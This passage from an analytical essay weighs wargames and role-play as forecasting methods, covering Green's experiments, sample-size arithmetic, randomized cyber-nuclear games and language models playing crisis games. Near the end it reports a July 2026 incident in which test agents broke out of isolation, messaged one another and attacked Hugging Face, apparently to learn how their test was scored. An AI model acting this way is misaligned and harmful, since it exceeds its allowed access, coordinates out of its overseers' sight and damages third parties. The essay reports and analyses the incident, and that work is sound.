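| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
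| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 times. Green and a colleague had asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others what to expect, and their median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for role-play (40 percent).

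Of the cases tested, the dispute over the Euphrates is the closest to a crisis game. Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq was threatening to bomb it, and both had troops on the border. Nine of ten role-plays matched the actual outcome, and six of eight game theorists predicted it correctly. With so few attempts, the difference is weak evidence that role-playing predicts better.

### Objections to the experiments

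The dropped drug case was the only one in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. J. Scott Armstrong left it out of his analysis of Green's first results, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), because it did not involve two sides dealing with each other. The reason is sensible, but he had already seen the scores. He was also hardly neutral, since he and his colleagues had collected much of the role-play data, and he discloses that he promised Green publication before the reviewers reported, provided Green could answer their objections reasonably.

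Experimenters who expect role-play to do best may also steer the players without meaning to. Armstrong raised this possibility but said there was little evidence that people in experiments try to please the researcher. A stronger answer is that the players did not know how the real dispute had ended, so they could not have tried to reproduce it.

Green did not really test game theory either. He had students rate the experts' explanations for signs that they had applied the theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. He later conceded that there was no evidence of anyone building a formal model. This matters little for judging crisis games, since the important comparison is between acting out a conflict and just thinking about it.

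A more serious problem is the list of possible decisions. Green compiled most of the lists after the disputes were over, and the right answer was always on them. The role-players also knew the options and had to match their decision to one of them. A government facing a new crisis has no such list, and any list its planners wrote would omit the moves that would never occur to them, which Schelling thought games were good at finding. The people who wrote the descriptions of the disputes usually knew the outcome too, and could have unwittingly included the details that turned out to matter.

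Role-play also has alternatives that Green's main comparison left out. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to name similar past conflicts and base their forecasts on how those had ended. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who simply used their judgment. This method was less accurate than role-play, but it takes one expert instead of a roomful of students. It would be much harder to use for AGI because nobody can point to an earlier case that is similar enough.

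The experiments are still the best evidence that role-play can forecast anything. They support a fairly narrow claim, that people who act out a confrontation between known parties over a known issue are more likely to reach the decision the real parties made than people who read about it.

A game about AGI is much harder to get right. Its players make a long series of decisions, each depending on the last, and a facilitator invents the consequences. Suppose players make the realistic choice 62 percent of the time, as Green's did, and a game contains five such choices in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.62⁵, or about 9 percent. For the outcome to be realistic, the facilitator's rulings on the technology would also have to be right.

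Repeating a role-play helped a great deal in most cases. A single role-play was wrong 38 percent of the time, but the most common answer across all the role-plays of a dispute was right in seven cases out of eight. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the real government gave in to the artists' demands but most role-play groups settled on something less. More runs of that one would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Proud Prophet and Dark Winter were each run only once, so neither has a majority result to rely on.

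### What four runs or forty-three can show

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, and all four groups wanted to shut down infected machines. Four runs are too few to show that nearly any group would, because the 95 percent interval for the true frequency runs from about 40 percent to 100. If only 40 percent of such groups wanted this, the chance of four in a row would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, and the lower end of the interval is conventionally set where that chance falls to 2.5 percent.

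For *n* runs that all turn out the same way, the lower end is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*.

| Runs, all with the same outcome | Lower end of the 95 percent interval | A game with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | Proud Prophet |
| 4 | 40% | Robot Insurgency |
| 10 | 69% | Viral Uplift |
| 43 | 92% | Intelligence Rising, main study |

The same calculation applies to events that never happened in the games. No team in Intelligence Rising that was ready to deploy transformative AI held it back for safety. If teams had faced that choice in all 43 games, the true rate of holding back could still be as high as 8 percent.

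The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they rarely are. The same three people ran all 43 games and may have nudged their players in similar ways. If the games therefore gave only as much information as ten independent ones, the lower end of the range would drop from 92 percent to 69 percent.

A narrow interval also applies only to groups like those that played, under the same rules and in the same story. If RAND ran Robot Insurgency a thousand times, it could learn almost exactly how often people who accept its invitations want to switch the machines off, but not how often AI agents attack power stations, since they do so in every run. Generalising about AI crises requires different scenarios, and the sample size should then be the number of scenarios, not the number of runs. RAND had nine scenarios by autumn 2025, all from one research programme. Green's evidence has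 the same limit, since his 105 role-plays cover only eight disputes.

### Wargames run as experiments

Repeating a game is more useful when organisers change only one thing between groups. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of "Our State", in a dispute with the equally strong "Other State" over a territory called the Gray Region. The teams faced a milder crisis and a more severe one.

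The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a secret way into the computer networks the enemy used to control its nuclear weapons. Others learned that their own networks had a weakness. A third set had both, and a fourth had neither. The researchers compared how often teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch them, or attacked the enemy's nuclear forces.

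Many scholars had expected the weakness to be the most dangerous condition, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons may fire them first. Schneider and her co-authors found no immediate pressure to do so. They worried more about teams with a way into the enemy's networks, whose overconfidence led them into aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. Teams that knew of a weakness of their own were more inclined to hand launch authority down the chain of command or to a machine, which could lead to an unintended launch.

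Random assignment makes these comparisons informative. In RAND's cyber exercise of 1995, both the script and the seniority of the players changed, so nobody could tell which had made the later groups more hesitant. With 115 teams assigned at random, differences in seniority and temperament should roughly balance out.

Even this experiment could detect large effects but would miss many modest ones. Its four conditions had about 29 teams each. If half the teams in one condition attacked, chance alone could move that figure by about 18 percentage points in either direction. An AGI exercise with four runs, two in each condition, could detect almost no effects.

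Experimental games are still unusual. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) complain that the "guild-like communities" around wargaming have often resisted methods that the social sciences adopted long ago. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) want political scientists to use games to study events that are rare or hard to observe. They argue that players behave more realistically than people filling in a questionnaire. Players stay engaged for longer, discuss decisions with others and face the consequences, and organisers can recruit people who resemble real decision makers.

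Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College reviewed the article in *Article Review 157* (2022). She accepts that games may come closer to reality than surveys, but says this does not make them close enough. An official who knows that the cities on the map are imaginary may not behave as he would if millions of people were about to die. A finding from one scenario may also not hold in another, and the person deciding the outcomes may have "their thumb on the scale".

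Tecott also noticed a tension in the case for games. The article advises designers to aim for realism and not prediction, yet it recommends games for finding out what causes people to act as they do, and anyone who knows the cause can predict something about the effect. She thinks a well-designed game, repeated many times, should change a researcher's estimate of how likely a given response is. The 2023 experiment supports her view. It gives some reason to expect that a cabinet with a secret advantage will take more risks than the same cabinet without one, though it can't be used to predict whether there will be a nuclear war.

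### Language models as players

Running games with 115 human teams takes a lot of work. Language models could play thousands of games at little cost, but they may not play as people do.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same scenario. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion among imaginary team members. Those discussions were poor, and the team members agreed with one another far too readily.

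Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did. This makes it less likely that a model would play a Chinese minister differently from an American one. The models in the study are now several generations old, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison before applying the result to current models.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another as leaders of nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the 21 games. No model gave in to its opponent, even under severe pressure. In the Cold War games that Pauly studied, human players used nuclear weapons in two of 26. The rules and scenarios differed, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

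Running more games doesn't close the gap between a model's behavior and people's. Suppose human officials would use a nuclear weapon in 10 percent of such crises and a model does so in 95 percent. After 10,000 games, a researcher would know the model's rate to within about half a percentage point, but it would still be 85 points above the human rate. Payne himself thinks such simulations are valuable only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. That means running games with people as well, at least until the models have matched them in enough different scenarios to justify some trust.

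Language models can be useful when they don't need to behave like officials. The designers of Intelligence Rising could have models play a thousand games to check whether a rule, such as victory for a three-point lead, makes attacks almost unavoidable. A planner could ask for moves the players overlooked, then judge each one on its merits, as anyone could with the kerosene in Tehran. A government that expects to rely on a language model for advice in a crisis has good reason to study how that model behaves, whether or not it behaves like a person.

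### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 was similar enough to the AI games to compare with them. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

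METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was being scored.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Attacks on vehicles, power and water; 26 dead in Los Angeles | Break-in at one company |
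| Time until someone identified AI agents as the attackers | About a week | Nine days from the start |
| Who had to respond first | The president's advisers | The two companies |
| Who controlled the agents | Nobody | OpenAI, imperfectly |
| Motive | Unknown | Probably to learn how a test was scored |

The times are similar, but for different reasons. RAND's writers had the players learn the answer after a week because the exercise needed a second turn. OpenAI took nine days to trace agents that were running on its own systems. Investigators would have much less evidence if an AI had copied itself elsewhere or a government was trying to stay hidden. We can therefore learn little from the incident about the hard case that worried RAND's players, in which Washington has to choose between confronting China and asking for its help.

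The response looked quite unlike the exercise. The companies dealt with the emergency, and METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined what had happened. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks. The government's public reaction was slower and less dramatic than anything the players discussed. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Other incidents had happened by then, so nobody can say how much of this reaction the July attack caused.

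RAND's players had wanted a private channel to Beijing for such emergencies, and on 25 September the United States announced one with China for AI incidents. The announcement shows that the idea was practical, but not that the exercises had any part in it.

The incident fits one of RAND's findings well. Players in several scenarios complained that the government depended on AI companies to tell it what their systems were doing, and in July the company whose agents had carried out the attack was also the one that identified them. But anyone who knew where the experts worked could have predicted this dependence without a game. The incident would have been a better test of the game's results if most people had doubted the finding beforehand.

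It also showed that a scenario opening with a meeting of the president's advisers leaves out the days before, when two companies are working out what happened and may not yet know that the problem is national. The European exercise with FlowGPT came closer to covering this period, because its officials spent much of their time debating whether they were in a crisis.

One case that goes as expected is compatible with a true frequency as low as 2.5 percent, by the arithmetic used above. The comparison is even weaker than that suggests, because somebody who picks the points of comparison after the event will usually find a few that match, as admirers of the SIGMA games did with the dates of the bombing and the landing at Da Nang. For a fairer test, organisers would need to write down their expectations before the next incident, including how long attribution will take, who will act first and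 what the government will do in the first month. RAND's notes from its 52 sessions would be a good place to start.
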